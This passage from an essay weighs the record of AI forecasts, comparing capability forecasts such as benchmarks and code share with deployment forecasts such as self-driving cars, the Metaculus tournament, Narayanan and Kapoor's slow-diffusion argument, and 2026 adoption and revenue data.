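| No product to sell | Researchers, 2016: an even chance of automated truck driving by 2027. Probably too early | Hypermind entrants, 2021: about 50 percent on MATH by 2025. The wait was under a quarter of the forecast |

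Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that sells the Claude models, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of the code the company merged in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, at just over 80 percent, and Anthropic has strong reason to use its own product. Amodei could point to single products that reached 90 percent sooner. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude wrote about 90 percent of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

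In both columns the seller was more optimistic, and in both rows language models did better against the forecast than vehicles did. This is weak evidence, because each cell holds only one hand-picked example. But people who contrast the two records usually compare Musk's cell with Hypermind's, which differ in both speaker and subject, and attribute the whole gap to the subject. Some forecasters also don't fit the pattern of sellers being more optimistic. Hinton was not selling radiology software when he told people to stop training radiologists, and Pratt, whose employer sold cars, was among the most careful forecasters of self-driving.

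### How many separate cases there are

The eight failed car promises and the four language-model surprises in one tournament are weaker evidence than they seem, because the cases within each set are not fully independent. Companies trained larger models on more text, which raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, so a forecaster who underestimated the growth of the models was bound to miss on all three. The car companies had listened to the same optimists, and their engineers then ran into the same long list of rare situations.

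Statisticians have a formula for how many independent cases a group of related ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always miss together. If r is 0.5, the eight car promises count as 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8, independent cases, and the four tournament results count as 4 / 2.5, or 1.6. Adding more examples of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 2 when r is 0.5. Nobody has measured r for either group, but even if it were 0.2, the eight promises would count as only about three cases.

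One crude way to allow for this is to count each technology once. Doubters were right about cars, radiology and Watson, and believers were right about language models, so one event in four happened. Someone who always says 10 percent beats someone who always says 50 percent only if fewer than 30 percent of the events happen, so the 10 percent forecaster narrowly wins. Leaving Watson out is reasonable, because IBM seldom gave dates, but then one event in three happened and the 10 percent forecaster loses.

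### A tournament with both kinds of question

A fairer test would ask the same people both kinds of question and fix the questions in advance. The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament came close. Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament's forecasts in 2019, and the entrants competed for prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

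Metaculus combined the entrants' forecasts for each question into one probability distribution. Prieto then looked up how much probability the crowd had placed below the true value, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant more progress. A result of 50 percent means the true value fell in the middle of the forecast, and 95 percent means progress was much faster than the crowd thought likely. If the crowd has no bias, these percentages should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions.

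A standard statistical test found no sign that the crowd was biased in either direction across all 69 questions. But the result changed when Prieto split the questions into their four types.

| Type of question | Example | The crowd's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The best score on a test of text or images | Too low |
| Computing | The performance of graphics chips per dollar | Too high |
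| Publications | The number of papers in one branch of machine learning by a date | Too high |
| Economic measures | The market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, possibly by chance |

The crowd looked unbiased because two opposite errors cancelled. Prieto would have found that it underestimated AI if the organisers had asked only about benchmarks, and that it overestimated AI if they had asked only about chips and papers. By his tests, the gap between benchmarks and the other question types was too large to be due to chance, although the evidence was less clear for the economic questions.

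Prieto's tests treat each question as a separate case, which makes the results look stronger than they are. In a discussion below the post, he said that the biggest misses on computing came from one event, a rise in the price of graphics chips. He attributed the rise to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, both of which passed. Several wrong answers about computing therefore amount to little more than one independent error.

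Prieto had other doubts. Some questions about computing used the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that have little to do with AI because they mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and nobody else had thoroughly checked his work. He was about 80 percent confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks up to then, but he didn't assume this would continue, because forecasters had probably learned from it. AI Digest's readers came close on most of the benchmarks for 2025, which is some evidence that forecasters did learn.

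The crowd was also not very accurate. Prieto used a log score, which compares the probability the crowd gave to the true value with the probability that an even spread over the whole range would have given it. Higher is better, and zero means the crowd did no better than an even spread. The average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. In base-2 logarithms, this means the crowd typically gave the true value about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would, compared with 4.5 times for all numerical questions.

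Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, objected to two of these comparisons. Only about 70 percent of the forecasts beat the even spread, which Prieto had counted as a weak result. Mühlbacher pointed out that someone who knows the exact odds for the total of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three, because an unlikely total comes up on the other throws. He also noted that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer, which was unusual for the site and made them harder. Prieto accepted that this could matter.

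The tournament's forecasts missed by a wide margin in both directions. Minerva's paper was published the day before the deadline, but none of the biggest surprises came from a paper published that day. When the crowd was too optimistic, the actual result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th percentile and the median.

These results support the idea that people underestimate what AI can do, but they are thin evidence that people overestimate what it changes, because questions about chips and papers don't measure deployment. Even the errors about computing went in both directions. This crowd expected chips to get cheaper faster than they did, while the groups in the 2022 tournament expected far too little growth in spending on training runs. The economic questions were the closest to real-world effects, and the error on them was small enough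 to be chance.

### The argument for slow spread

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's performance on tests will keep improving faster than its real-world effects. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they separate four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, a person or firm deciding to use a product, and the product spreading through society. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention does little to speed up the others. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades.

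Electricity is also their main historical case. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, the benefits hardly appeared in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by adding electric power to existing factories. The gains came when they rebuilt the factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Their account of cars fits the record well. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went from beginner to champion in hours, because losing a game does no harm. A driverless car also learns by driving, but its developers can let it drive a little more only once it is safe enough, and this cycle took two decades. Similar constraints slow progress in medicine. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, an American company that sells hospital records software, looked accurate in the company's own tests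 but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis.

For ordinary office work they rely on hours of use. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but their use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

This argument doesn't require progress on benchmarks to slow down. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers in 2025 not to take the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as support for their view. Their favourite example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who published forecasts for 2026 in 2021. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and those about its social effects mostly wrong in direction, which he conceded in a debate with one of them. Because one person made both kinds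 of forecast, the difference in accuracy can't come from who made them.

### The argument for fast software

The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The group thinks the two looked only at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. A sepsis predictor had to be bought, installed and taught to staff, all with the hospital's approval. Watson for Oncology needed the same approval, whereas a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without it. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

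Such surveys are hard to interpret, however. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association poll in which only about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than in 2023. Most of the doctors who "used AI" in that poll used it for tasks like transcribing notes. The two figures for nearly the same behaviour differ by a factor of six.

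The AI Futures Project also disputes the argument about cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, it argues, so two decades can't be a fixed limit on learning. The two decades reflect how many examples the software of the time needed, and future systems may need fewer. This is a fair objection to the word "limit", but it doesn't help much in forecasting the next ten years unless someone can predict when the improvement will come.

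*AI is not normal technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of generative AI with personal computers, which people had to buy. It argues that search engines, social media and smartphones, which took years to spread, are more similar to AI. Surveys of adults also leave out companies that connect AI directly to their own software, and probably miss the heaviest users. Choosing a comparison is another kind of selection, because a forecast based on electricity gives decades and one based on smartphones gives years, and nobody can show in advance which one AI will resemble.

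The same LessWrong essay objects to arguing from past predictions of sudden change that failed, because that argument, taken far enough, would rule out any change larger than those people have already seen. Its example is the chess master David Levy, who bet in 1968 that no chess program would beat him in a match within ten years, and won the bet in 1978. In 1996 he was just as sure that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to none. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Levy's forecast of no change held for the decade it covered, but that success did not help him tell when to stop making such forecasts.

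Narayanan and Kapoor also made capability forecasts of this kind, and these look more likely to be wrong. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their LessWrong critic cites an extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models match human superforecasters by the middle of 2027. The prediction still stands, because matching superforecasters is not the same as outperforming them. But predicting no change in what AI can do is the method that failed on the MATH benchmark.

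### Adoption and revenue in 2026

By 2026 both sides could cite figures that supported their view. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on an unchanged Census question. If the share keeps rising by half a point a month, half of firms will use AI by early 2031, a little over eight years after ChatGPT's release. That would be quick compared with the spread of electricity but very slow by Silicon Valley's standards. The share counts any use of AI, however slight.

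McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

Software development is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor because AI is furthest along there. In the Persuasion interview, Narayanan agrees that AI now writes most code but says the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and then checking, delivering and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the writing, and the other two parts have grown. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity*, supports this. It found that AI raised coding activity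 by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

Revenue is the critics' best evidence. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reported that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue had grown more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT took off. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion. By August 2026, OpenAI alone had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, and Anthropic had passed $65 billion, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion*. If those reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than three times the annualised revenue that all three companies had eight months earlier. By comparison, Waymo had revenue of about $350 million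 a year after five years of public driverless service.

The number of firms using AI can grow slowly while spending grows very fast if a minority of customers use AI heavily. This would fit the AI Futures Project's forecast, which depends mainly on early use by AI companies, governments and the military. It would also fit the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who never denied that some people would adopt AI quickly and who can still question what customers are getting for their money.

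AI Digest's readers expected only about half the true revenue for the end of 2025. Revenue is a measure of deployment, so this result is an exception to the rule that forecasters are too cautious about capability and too hopeful about deployment. It comes from a single question with an out-of-date starting number, but it suggests that general-purpose software may differ from cars and cancer advice in how fast it spreads, as well as in how fast it improves.

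Product design can also remove a barrier to adoption quickly. AI as Normal Technology emphasized that, almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. Most people had never learned which model to pick from the menu. GPT-5 then began switching to such a model automatically, and within days daily use among free users rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

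These figures don't cover the deepest disagreement, which is whether AI will soon speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project expected in 2025 that this would begin within two to ten years. Its writers predict a very steep curve with no sudden break. They compare it with Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point, and add, "But you still wouldn’t want to ski down it." A forecaster who extended the trend and one who assumed no change would make very different predictions on such a curve.

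Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in July, said that his framework is correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. On its own, that exception would mean that the event most likely to prove him wrong could not count against him. But he also made a claim that could be proved wrong, that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The AI Futures Project's window runs from 2027 to 2035, so nobody can score either forecast yet.
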